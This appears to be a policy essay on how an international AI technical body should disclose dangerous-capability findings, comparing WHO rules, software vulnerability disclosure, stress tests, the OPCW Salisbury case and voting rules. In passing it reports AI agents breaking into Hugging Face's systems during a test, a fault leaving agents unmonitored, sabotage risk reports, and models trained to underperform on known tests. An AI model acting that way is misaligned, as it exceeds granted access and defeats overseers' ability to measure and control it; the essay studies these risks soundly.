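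The second heading should have no place in the technical body's criteria. The American government weighs the public's safety against its own wish to use a flaw, and critics can reasonably suspect it of giving that wish too much weight. The technical body would have no spies of its own, but under the November text of the draft agreement, the United States and China would receive all its findings and could veto its decisions, and both might want to keep a powerful method of attack for themselves.

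### Seven questions

These standards deal with different dangers, but they ask many of the same questions:

| Question | Health regulations | Duty to warn | Vulnerabilities process |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is the danger, and how soon could it happen? | Size of the risk, and need for immediate controls | Death, serious injury or kidnapping, and only if impending | Damage that an attack could do |
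| How sure is the finding? | Scientific evidence | "Credible and specific" information | No separate factor |
| Who can act on it? | States that need it to respond | The victim or those who protect them | The software's maker and users |
| Does a narrower audience suffice? | Other states first, in confidence | Only the people in danger | Usually the maker first |
| What would an attacker gain? | No separate factor | Knowledge of sources and methods | A lesson from the repair |
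| Is it already known? | Publication only if other information is out | No need to warn a victim who knows | Only flaws that are not yet public |
| What would publication cost in future cooperation? | Consultation with the state | Waiver to protect foreign partners | Relations with companies and governments |

The clause in Article XIII expressly addresses only the severity of the danger, and it excludes any danger short of extinction. The Director-General could consider the other questions when deciding whether publication "may be necessary", but the clause does not require her to.

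If a finding is already known, that counts in favour of releasing it under the health regulations but against releasing it under the duty to warn. These rules are compatible because they concern what different people know. If the public has heard a rumour about a dangerous model, an official account can correct exaggerations while telling attackers little that is new. If every hospital has already received a confidential warning, telling them again adds nothing. The Director-General should therefore consider separately what defenders know and what attackers know.

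A technical body has to consider that its warning could help attackers. The WHO can mostly ignore the possibility that a warning will make an outbreak worse, because a virus can't use the information. The vulnerabilities process has the most useful treatment of this risk. It makes officials compare what attackers would learn with how many people would install a repair, the comparison Shevlane and Dafoe recommended for research papers.

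A body could turn these questions into fixed thresholds, as the duty to warn does, or weigh the answers against each other, as officials do in the vulnerabilities process. Thresholds are easier for outsiders to check. But a finding that fell just short of the threshold for certainty would stay secret even if the danger was enormous and publication would help no attacker. Weighing the answers avoids this problem but makes it easy to justify almost any decision afterwards.

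### A simple calculation

The arithmetic of weighing is easy to write down. Let *B* be the amount by which publishing one layer of a finding would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Let *M*, *R* and *C* be the amounts by which it would increase that chance through misuse, racing between developers, and lost cooperation with testers. The Director-General should release the layer if

*B* > *M* + *R* + *C*.

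The following numbers are invented, and all are in percentage points, so 0.10 means one chance in a thousand.

| | Headline result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed (*B*) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Risk added through misuse (*M*) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Risk added through racing (*R*) | 0.02 | 0 |
| Risk added through lost cooperation (*C*) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Overall reduction in risk | 0.06 | −0.04 |

The Director-General should publish the headline result because doing so makes a catastrophe less likely, but withhold the method because releasing it makes one more likely.

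She would be wrong to treat the finding as a single package. Publishing both layers would remove 0.11 points of risk and add 0.09, a net reduction of 0.02. That is better than publishing nothing, but only a third of the reduction she could achieve by publishing the headline alone.

Comparing publication only with silence can also mislead her, because warning a narrower audience may do more good. Suppose a confidential warning to governments and software companies would remove 0.08 points of risk and add 0.01. Its net benefit would be 0.07 points, slightly more than the headline's 0.06. Publishing the headline afterwards would remove at most another 0.02 points, and would do more harm than good if it still added most of the risks in the table.

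Industrial secrets have no separate term here. They matter only if publishing them would make developers less cooperative or help someone build a dangerous model. Someone who believes the public has a right to know about dangers would want to add a term for that right.

### Deciding when nobody knows the numbers

No one could measure these quantities to two decimal places, but the Director-General can still ask how wrong an estimate would have to be to change her decision. For the headline result, the other two added risks total 0.02, so her decision would change if the racing term exceeded 0.08, four times the original estimate. It would also change if the risk removed were below 0.04. For the method, her decision would change only if publication removed more than 0.05 points of risk, over five times the estimate.

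The decision to withhold the method is therefore fairly safe in this example, but publishing the headline is a less safe decision because its benefits depend on whether people act on the warning. After the Mythos Preview results, ministers and regulators passed on the warning quickly, but it is unclear how many companies became safer. An estimate of the benefit could easily be more than twice the true figure.

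Unlikely possibilities can also decide the matter. Suppose the Director-General thinks there is a 75% chance that the racing term is 0.02, but a 25% chance that the finding would set off a reckless race and the term would be 0.30. The average is

0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.09,

which is above the limit of 0.08. She should withhold the headline for now, even though publication would probably be beneficial.

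She might do better to wait. If a month of confidential talks with the leading developers would reveal which racing term was correct, and the delay would reduce the benefit of a warning by 0.01, she could publish only in the favourable case. That case has a probability of 75% and would give a net benefit of 0.05, so waiting would give an average net benefit of about 0.04, compared with −0.01 for immediate publication. Officials who wait can still publish later, but they cannot undo publication, so waiting is worthwhile when they expect to learn something important soon. However, they can also use a promise to investigate further as an excuse for never deciding.

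A more cautious official might ignore average outcomes and choose the option whose worst case is least bad. This rule does not help much here, because publishing a finding might inspire an attack, withholding it might leave everyone unprepared for the danger, and either could end in catastrophe.

The tie-breaking rule in the duty to warn is more promising if the technical body applies it to each layer separately. When the estimates are too vague to decide, the body could lean towards publishing a carefully worded headline and against publishing a method. A headline usually helps attackers less than a method does and is more useful to ordinary people. One exception would be a headline that revealed an entirely new kind of attack.

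### What bank regulators can learn by saying less

Bank regulators run stress tests to estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession or a similar shock. They then have to choose how much to publish about each bank. In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner (2018) modeled this choice mathematically and found that publishing part of the results can be better than publishing everything or nothing.

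Their explanation begins with the Hirshleifer effect, named after an economist who pointed out that information can make insurance impossible. A hundred homeowners can share the risk of fire as long as nobody knows whose house will burn. Once everybody knows, no insurer will cover that house. Banks can similarly protect themselves by selling a risky asset for a fixed price, but only if buyers do not know too much about which banks are weak.

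In the model, a bank owns an asset that will be worth θ + ε. The regulator's test reveals θ. Nobody can predict ε, which averages zero. The bank gains an extra benefit if it has at least a certain amount of cash, for example enough to pay its debts. Before learning the asset's final value, the bank can sell it to investors, who pay what they expect it to be worth given what the regulator has published.

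In an invented example, each of three banks needs 100. In bad times their assets have expected values of 110, 90 and 70, and luck can raise or lower each value by up to 50, with every amount equally likely. The banks do not know their own test results.

If the regulator publishes nothing, investors offer 90, the average value of the banks' assets. No bank can raise the 100 it needs by selling, so all three keep their assets and hope these bring in enough cash. Their chances are 60%, 40% and 20%, so on average 1.2 banks succeed. If the regulator publishes everything, the strongest bank can sell for 110, while the other two still have to keep their assets and hope. The average rises to 1.6.

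But the regulator can do better by giving the first two banks a pass and the third a fail. Investors cannot tell the two passing banks apart, so they offer each 100, and both are safe. The average is now 2.2.

In good times, with expected values of 130, 110 and 90, the best policy is to publish nothing. All three banks can then sell for 110, whereas full publication would leave the weakest relying on luck. An earlier draft by Goldstein and Leitner summarised the general result as no disclosure in normal times and partial disclosure in bad times.

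In Goldstein and Leitner's model (final version published in September 2018), the best disclosure policy changes when banks know their own strength. A strong bank may refuse to sell its asset for much less than it is worth, so the regulator has to tell investors more about the bank. The regulator may need several grades to do this, and under some further assumptions full disclosure can be the only optimal policy.

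A weak bank becomes safer when investors confuse it with a strong one, because the strong bank in effect subsidises it. The comparison with AI fails here, because a dangerous AI model is no safer when people confuse it with a harmless one, and its users may take fewer precautions. The banking model therefore gives the technical body no reason to hide which AI systems are dangerous.

Disclosure also does a different kind of harm in the bank model, where banks lose insurance but nobody uses the test results to attack them. Investors are the only audience in that model, whereas the technical body would have to anticipate the reactions of attackers, hospitals, governments and rival developers all at once. The regulator also knows how common strong and weak banks are and how chance affects them, which is much more than anyone knows about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

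Some of the reasoning still applies. In Goldstein and Leitner's model, the regulator chooses a rule for grading the banks before seeing the results and can commit to following it. Without that commitment, the regulator might be tempted to pass a bank that should have failed, and the grades would lose their value. If the technical body promised in advance to publish every headline result above a stated level of danger, people would have some reason to feel reassured when it published nothing. If it decided case by case, they could not tell whether the model was safe or the body had withheld a result.

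Goldstein and Leitner also suggest that a regulator might sometimes do best to announce only what each bank must do, without explaining in detail how it performed. The technical body could similarly tell hospitals to disconnect a certain type of device from the internet without describing how a model had attacked it. But hospitals would have to trust the advice, and those that had to spend a lot of money to follow it might reasonably ask for evidence.

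A regulator also has to choose how much to reveal about the test. Leitner and Williams, in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, found that banks will game a test if they know how it works, but if they know nothing about it, they may avoid investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing. AI developers who knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them while leaving its dangerous abilities intact. If they knew nothing, they might remove useful knowledge of chemistry or computer security to avoid failing. The technical body could reduce both problems by telling developers which dangers it tests for and what result would count as a failure, while keeping the tasks secret.

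## What to release, to whom and when

A director who decides to publish a finding still has to choose which parts to release, to whom, and when. Article XIII(3) of the draft agreement contains no timetable and mentions only two audiences, the Parties and the public. Other institutions have worked out intermediate options, so they rarely have to choose between full publication and silence.

### The developers' reporting tiers

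*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, outlines one scheme for who should see the results of biological safety tests of AI. It gives the early thinking of members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

| Tier | Audience | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, the field of biology, the type of test, the participants' background, the models tested\*, sample tasks\*, the method of analysis\*, the main findings\*, full methods and results for public benchmarks, and the study's limitations |
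| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis of the results\*, and an outline of how the testers enhanced the model\* |
| 3 | Those who have to control the risk, such as the developer | Specific weaknesses in a model\*, training data, and private sets of test questions |

Of the five layers of a finding, the headline result is usually public, most of the method goes to trusted networks, and directly usable detail stays with the developer and perhaps a government agency.

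An asterisk means that the tier may depend on the result. For example, a public report would normally name the model, but it should leave out the name if the model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. The Forum makes an exception for models that people can already use, because outside experts could then help fix the problem. A later passage of the same brief has no such exception, so it is unclear what a tester should do about a dangerous open-weight model.

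The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a test finds no dangerous capability, since outsiders need the details to check a claim of safety and the details are less likely to help an attacker. When a test does find one, researchers might publish little more than an overall risk level. This is sensible for any single test, but readers can then guess a result from how much is published. If a developer publishes scores and sample tasks for nine tests and only a one-line risk rating for the tenth, readers can guess that the tenth found a dangerous capability. A technical body could partly prevent this by publishing the same short notice after every test and adding detail later for tests that found no dangerous capability.

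The companies that make the models wrote these rules, and they have an interest in saying little about bad news. The rules also mix different reasons for secrecy. The brief recommends keeping training data private because of misuse, attention hazards and "proprietary concerns", but only the first two relate to public safety. A director could use the tiers and still ask which of these reasons applied to each item.

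The tiers remain preliminary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists eight later briefs, the most recent from July 2026, but no revised version.

### What outside readers need to know

While the Forum started from what might be dangerous to publish, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, started from what an outside scientist needs to judge a test. After consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, they drew up 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Under these criteria, a report should give the exact version of the model, the active safeguards, the number of questions and the scores of human experts. It should also state what result would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

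STREAM and the Forum differ on whether to publish details of elicitation, the work testers do to improve a model's performance. STREAM gives a report credit for describing this work publicly. The Forum would restrict most of the description to trusted networks, though it acknowledges that many experts would publish it. For the public, it suggests releasing rough indications, such as the number of hours testers spent on elicitation.

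In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM criteria to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. Even so, none contained a sample question from a benchmark, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what would disprove its conclusions.

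Danger was probably not the main reason the three companies left out sample questions. The Forum, to which all three belong, had recommended in March that every benchmark report include a sample question, with dangerous words removed if necessary. The companies published their reports after that, between April and June.

Reed and colleagues also show how a missing detail can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, which suggests that o3 was no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which is behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated the format, but a reader could not have known that it hid the difference between the models.

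These reports predate STREAM, so they do not show whether developers have adopted it. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, noted in August that setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and that reports still do not always mention the setting.

When a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement about it in the report. The report then loses no credit for leaving the detail out. The technical body could use the same arrangement by showing its own secret evidence to a national institute and publishing the institute's statement.

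### From silence to a detailed report

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider a newer kind of test, in which outside evaluators work in a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. They describe four levels of public disclosure:

1. **Nothing.** The public does not learn that the assessment took place.
2. **A statement.** The evaluators name the developer and give the purpose and dates.
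3. **A summary.** They add their main findings, recommendations and uncertainties, and explain what access they had.
4. **A detailed report.** They also publish their methods, evidence and reasoning.

Announcing only that a review took place can do harm, because people may assume it went well. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct mistakes and remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it looked bad.

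They expect some developers to resist, since assessments are voluntary and a detailed report exposes more. One option they discuss is an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the assessment's purpose and dates. The technical body would not need such a clause, because developers could not refuse its tests.

The proposal dates from September 2026. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded assessments, and Anthropic's chief executive has also promised continuing access. These commitments don't guarantee reports as frequent or detailed as Charnock and colleagues want.

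### Sharing with selected governments

A finding that is too sensitive for the public may still be useful to other governments. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, asked what the British and American AI institutes should tell the other members of an international network of such institutes. For each kind of information she asked whether it was commercially sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone to build more capable AI or to misuse it. Her answers fall into three groups:

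- **Share by default:** lessons about running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident.
- **Decide case by case:** early research, forecasts of capabilities, detailed test methods, and test results for models already on the market.
- **Withhold for now:** test results for unreleased models, access to those models, developers' technical secrets, and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies. An institute might still share these with one trusted ally.

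The date matters as much as the content. A test result moves from the last group to the middle one on the day the model goes on sale, because competitors then gain less from a leak. But other governments would benefit most from a warning before that day, while they still had time to prepare.

Thurnherr is cautious partly because the institutes depend on companies' cooperation. She expects this concern to fade if the institutes gain the power to compel companies to share information, a power the technical body would have under Article XIII. The risk of leaks would remain, and would grow with the number of Parties.

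Thurnherr's proposal was personal and did not bind either institute. The American institute became CAISI in June 2025, with a stronger focus on national security and competitiveness. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Most measurement methods are in the groups that she thought safe or possible to share, but early warnings about unreleased models are not.

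### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the US government appoint a coordinator for early warnings about AI capabilities that could threaten public safety. Finders, such as developers and independent researchers, would send evidence to the coordinator, who would pass the important reports to defenders, mainly government agencies responsible for a particular danger. The defenders would get as much time as possible to respond before the public heard about the capability.

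In one hypothetical case, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and the developer use that skill to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers do. In the other, someone improves a freely available biological design tool so that it gives real help in designing pathogens. Nobody can withdraw the tool, but agencies can follow its progress and develop countermeasures.

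The experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained that definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Vague definitions could lead companies to report too much, to protect themselves from blame, or too little, if they feared that the law would not protect a report. The coordinator could miss an important report in either case.

The plan would have strengthened the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have since made a similar arrangement among themselves. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, they agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This gives rival developers some of the warning they need, but it gives a health ministry or a power company no right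 to be warned.

NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop on the subject in May 2026. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety information from a formal report to the authorities after an incident. A frightening test result with no incident would presumably belong to the continuing exchange.

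### Deadlines in software security

O'Brien and colleagues modelled their plan on the way that security researchers disclose flaws in software. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The finder privately gives the product's maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and a date for publication.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a repair. If several companies use the same code, a coordinator tells them together, so that one company's repair does not give the flaw away while the others are still exposed.
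3. The maker distributes the repair and customers install it.
4. The finder publishes the details. If the maker has missed the deadline, the finder usually publishes anyway.

Two well-known organisations set different deadlines. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports between the people who find flaws and the makers of the affected products. Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products.

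| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
| If a repair arrives in time | Publication normally follows the same schedule | Details follow 30 days after the repair |
| If attackers already use the flaw | Publication may come sooner | 7 days |
| Possible extension | For exceptional cases, such as a flaw in a technical standard | 14 days, if the repair is nearly ready |

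The deadline exists because makers used to leave private reports unanswered for months. It also limits the time an attacker has to find the flaw independently. Suppose the chance of an attacker finding it is 5% each month, an invented figure. The chance of discovery within *t* months is then 1 − 0.95ᵗ, which is about 7% after 45 days, 14% after three months and 46% after a year. A longer deadline gives the maker more time for a good repair but leaves customers unknowingly exposed for longer to anyone who finds the flaw first.

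In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of an extra step. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announces the maker and product, the date of the report and the deadline, but nothing about the flaw itself. Companies that depend on the product can then prepare to install a fix. The technical body could similarly announce that it had sent a developer an urgent finding and would say more by a certain date. But if few people had thought of testing the model for a particular danger, even this notice could be an attention hazard if it named the danger.

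### When nobody can apply a patch

Staged release can work well for AI when the developer runs the system itself. During an assessment at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found a fault that left some of the company's AI agents unmonitored. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic fixed it in less than a day. METR could then describe it publicly without helping anyone exploit it.

Many dangerous capabilities are not faults that a programmer can correct. A model that understands virology well enough to help vaccine researchers may also help someone who wants to cause harm. The developer can train it to refuse some requests, but users may find ways around the refusals. If the finding is that models of a certain size can now do something dangerous, it will remain true even if one developer changes its own model.

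In other cases a fix exists, but no single organisation can apply it. With an open-weight model, thousands of hospitals and DNA manufacturers may control the remaining defences, and a private report to the developer would not reach them.

A fixed deadline is a poor guide when nobody knows how to fix a weakness. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testers could share a model's specific weaknesses more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. With an open-weight model, the weakness would be just as usable after 12 months. In software, the threat of publication makes a negligent company fix a flaw, but it can't have that effect if no fix is known.

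The technical body could tie the release of a method to conditions instead of a date. For example, it might wait until most DNA manufacturers had improved their checks, or until the method had appeared elsewhere. The headline finding could still have a firm deadline. Without one, a developer or government could delay the warning indefinitely by promising that a fix was almost ready.

### AI-designed proteins and DNA orders

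Researchers at Microsoft followed a version of this procedure after finding a weakness in defences against biological weapons. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, to stop people from simply buying the genes for a toxin. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began investigating whether AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of toxins that the software would miss.

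The researchers worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the proteins. They generated tens of thousands of altered sequences, which the makers of several screening programs used to test their software. Some programs missed many of the sequences.

The researchers treated this like an unknown flaw in widely used software. They informed government officials and biosecurity specialists, and worked in confidence with DNA manufacturers and the developers of the screening programs. After the developers changed their software, the team tested it again. The programs now caught on average about 97% of the sequences that seemed most likely to work as harmful proteins.

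Wittmann, Horvitz and their co-authors waited until then to publish. They described the problem and the improvement in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after they had begun. That is roughly eight times Project Zero's normal deadline.

"Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools" was published without its most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds this material and decides who may see it. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and why they want it, and approved users accept limits on what they may do with it. This arrangement provides a system for getting withheld details to the right people. The lack of such a system was one reason experts rejected redaction in the dispute over publishing H5N1 bird flu research.

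The researchers had some advantages. The weakness was in the screening software, not the AI tools, so they did not need to recall any models. Few enough companies were involved that the researchers could talk to them privately, and most were willing to help. Microsoft also had no screening product of its own to protect.

About 3% of the most worrying sequences still got past the improved software, and some DNA sellers do not screen their orders at all. The paper also created a hazard by telling readers that AI could defeat screening. Its authors evidently judged that other protein designers would discover this anyway, and that sellers and governments needed a reason to keep improving their checks.

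### The Salisbury nerve agent

The OPCW, the chemical-weapons body, divided a finding in a different way in 2018. On 4 March someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer also became seriously ill. Eight days later Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that the poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent the Soviet Union had developed, and that Russia was probably responsible. Russia denied responsibility.

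Britain asked the OPCW to check its identification of the poison. OPCW inspectors took their own samples in Salisbury and collected blood from the victims. Independent laboratories then analysed the samples.

On 12 April the OPCW published a short summary. It confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and added that the sample was very pure. The summary did not name the chemical. The name and structure were in a confidential report, which the OPCW made available to all its member states. The OPCW did not say who had carried out the attack, because Britain had asked only about the chemical.

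This division let the public know the answer to the main question, whether the British government had identified the poison correctly, without revealing the molecule's structure. But the "trusted" circle contained more than 190 governments, including Russia's. The OPCW was keeping the structure from individuals and small groups, while accepting that any interested state would have it.

Withholding the evidence also allowed anyone with partial access to it to make claims that the public could not check. On 14 April Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, an incapacitating agent called BZ. Four days later the OPCW's Director-General explained that his staff had added a related substance to a control sample to test the laboratory's work, and that it had nothing to do with Salisbury. If the technical body publishes only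 a summary, it should expect selective leaks and prepare further details that it could release in response.

Some of the withheld information later became public. In November 2019, more than a year after the emergency, the member states agreed to add Novichok agents to the treaty's published lists of controlled chemicals. The agents had to be listed publicly so that the rules on declaring and inspecting such chemicals would clearly apply to them.

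### An outside reader for the redactions

A blacked-out passage in an AI report might contain dangerous instructions, a trade secret or something embarrassing. An independent reviewer who has read the full text can tell everyone else whether the missing text matters.

METR has done this for Anthropic. In October 2025 it reviewed the company's first report on the risk that its models might secretly work against people in ways that led to a catastrophe. METR (2025) says that Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. It did the same for a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the organisation asked four questions about the redactions:

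- What kind of information had Anthropic removed, and how much?
- Were its stated reasons correct?
- Had it struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's?
- Did anything it removed bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had removed five passages. It described four as intellectual property. METR agreed about three of these and considered the other commercially sensitive but not intellectual property. Anthropic gave "public safety reasons" for removing the fifth, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though part of one could have been published with little harm. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

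METR's review covered only what Anthropic had written and then blacked out. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some answers changed METR's assessment. METR did not judge whether those answers belonged in the public report, though it did reveal a few, including that an automated check of Anthropic's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. A company could therefore hide something from this kind of review by leaving it out of the first draft.

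METR's work at OpenAI shows how the terms of access can limit what an outside reviewer publishes. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. At the front of its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR assures readers that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. But Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI had the right to remove almost any information that was not already public. Under such terms, a reviewer can tell readers that information is missing but cannot publish it.

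A broader study of several developers had even looser terms. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies could withdraw without any announcement and could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and acknowledged that this was a subjective judgment.

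Readers can learn more if the reviewer describes what was left out. In a public comment about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed the omissions: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background about an interim report. He said none of them had affected the conclusions or the tone. A list like this lets a sceptical reader judge whether that claim is plausible.

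Reviews also remain optional. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that a trust had the authority to request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but had not done so. The technical body could make such a review automatic whenever it withheld part of a finding. Reviewers would need to understand both commercial secrets and dangerous methods, and each additional reader could leak them. METR limits that risk among its own staff through a policy with six levels of confidentiality, *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026).

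### Proving later what the body knew

If the technical body keeps a finding secret and a disaster follows, people will ask what it knew. It could produce a report dated two years earlier, but critics might suspect that someone wrote or altered it later. A cryptographic hash can rule this out without revealing the report in advance.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Anyone with the file can quickly recompute the code. Changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code or to recover an unknown file from its code.

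Scientists once used anagrams for a similar purpose. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters. Two years later he rearranged them into a Latin sentence, which showed that he had known the law in 1676.

A plain hash is unsafe for a short finding, because people can guess the text. If the headline must be one of 2,000 possible sentences, a curious reader can hash all 2,000 and see which code matches. The body should therefore add a long random string *r* to the message *m* and publish

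*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one text follows the other. To prove later what it knew, the body releases *r* and *m*, and anyone can check that they produce *c*. Until then *c* is useless to an attacker, provided that *r* stays secret.

The body could publish a separate code, with its own random string, for each layer of a finding. It could then reveal the headline after a month and the evidence after a year, and keep the method secret as long as it remained dangerous. Readers would know that the evidence had not changed since the body published the code.

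A hash proves that a document existed by a certain date, but not that its contents are true. A dishonest body could also publish hashes for two opposite conclusions and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Publishing exactly one numbered set of hashes for each test would help prevent this, because outsiders could count the sets that were never revealed. The body should also deposit the random strings with several independent institutions. Otherwise, a director who regretted a decision could delete them, and nobody could check the documents against the hashes.

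## Who decides, and who can overrule the decision

All these ways of releasing a finding depend on someone being willing to use them, and under Article XIII of the draft agreement that person is the Director-General. The governments she would be most likely to embarrass are those of the United States and China, which would also hire her, fund her organisation and decide whether she kept her job.

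### Appointment, renewal and recall

Under the November text, an Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can renew the appointment once. It can also recall her, and the text does not limit the reasons for doing so. The United States and China are the Council's only initial members, though it may expand. Its "proactive" decisions, which presumably include appointments and recalls, require consensus.

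If she published an alarming finding about an American model against the US government's wishes, the United States could not recall her alone, because China would have to agree and might welcome the embarrassment. But renewal also needs consensus, so either government could deny her a second term when her first four years ended. Either could also block the technical body's budget, which the Council adopts and its members pay for. She would be safest if she was already in her second term and the finding embarrassed only one of the two governments.

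Each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions. This probably includes decisions to publish, because under Article XIII the body shares the information once its head judges this necessary. However, the head does not have to tell the Council in advance, and a veto comes too late once the information is public. A head who wants to publish therefore has a reason not to consult anyone, even though consultation might reveal a mistake.

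The September text would give the Director-General more protection. Article III of *If Anyone Builds It* would require a two-thirds majority of the fifteen-member Council to appoint or recall her. If every member voted, recalling her would take ten votes, so even the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could not remove her by themselves.

In 2005, the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, but found too little support on the agency's 35-member Board, which reappointed him. The Board's size mattered because on a two-member council, the American objection would have been enough to block his reappointment.

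A large membership does not always prevent one state from forcing out the head of an international body. In April 2002 the United States persuaded members of the OPCW, the chemical-weapons body, to dismiss its first Director-General, José Bustani, during his second term. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. In 2003 the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but his successor was already in office.

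### The unilateralist's curse

The drafters could let several officials publish independently, since one director might be too timid, but this is risky. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Harmful actions therefore happen too often, even if every member is well-meaning and no more prone to optimism than to pessimism.

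Suppose that publishing a certain method would do more harm than good, and that each official has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking otherwise. If *N* officials can each publish alone, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

With *p* at 10%, the chance is 41% for five officials and 65% for ten.

The same problem occurs in reverse when everyone has to agree. If a warning is justified but each of five officials has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that someone blocks it is also 41%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a resolution. The American and Chinese vetoes over the technical body would work the same way.

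A majority vote is much better than either arrangement:

| Rule for five officials, each wrong 10% of the time | Chance of a wrongful release | Chance of blocking a justified warning |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

These figures assume that the officials make mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same faulty test report, they may all be wrong together, and the chance of a mistake is then 10% under every rule. Officials in one organisation would fall between these extremes, since they would read the same evidence but might interpret it differently.

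When officials cannot hold a vote, they can allow for the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much stronger for a simple case in which the value of an action and the error in each person's estimate both follow a standard bell curve around zero. If only one person can act, she should do so when her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. Few officials could put a number on their estimate, so a rule about who decides is more practical.

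*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, counters that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of punishment, and that a further rule against acting alone would suppress useful dissent. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret, though a vote that included the public might have released them.

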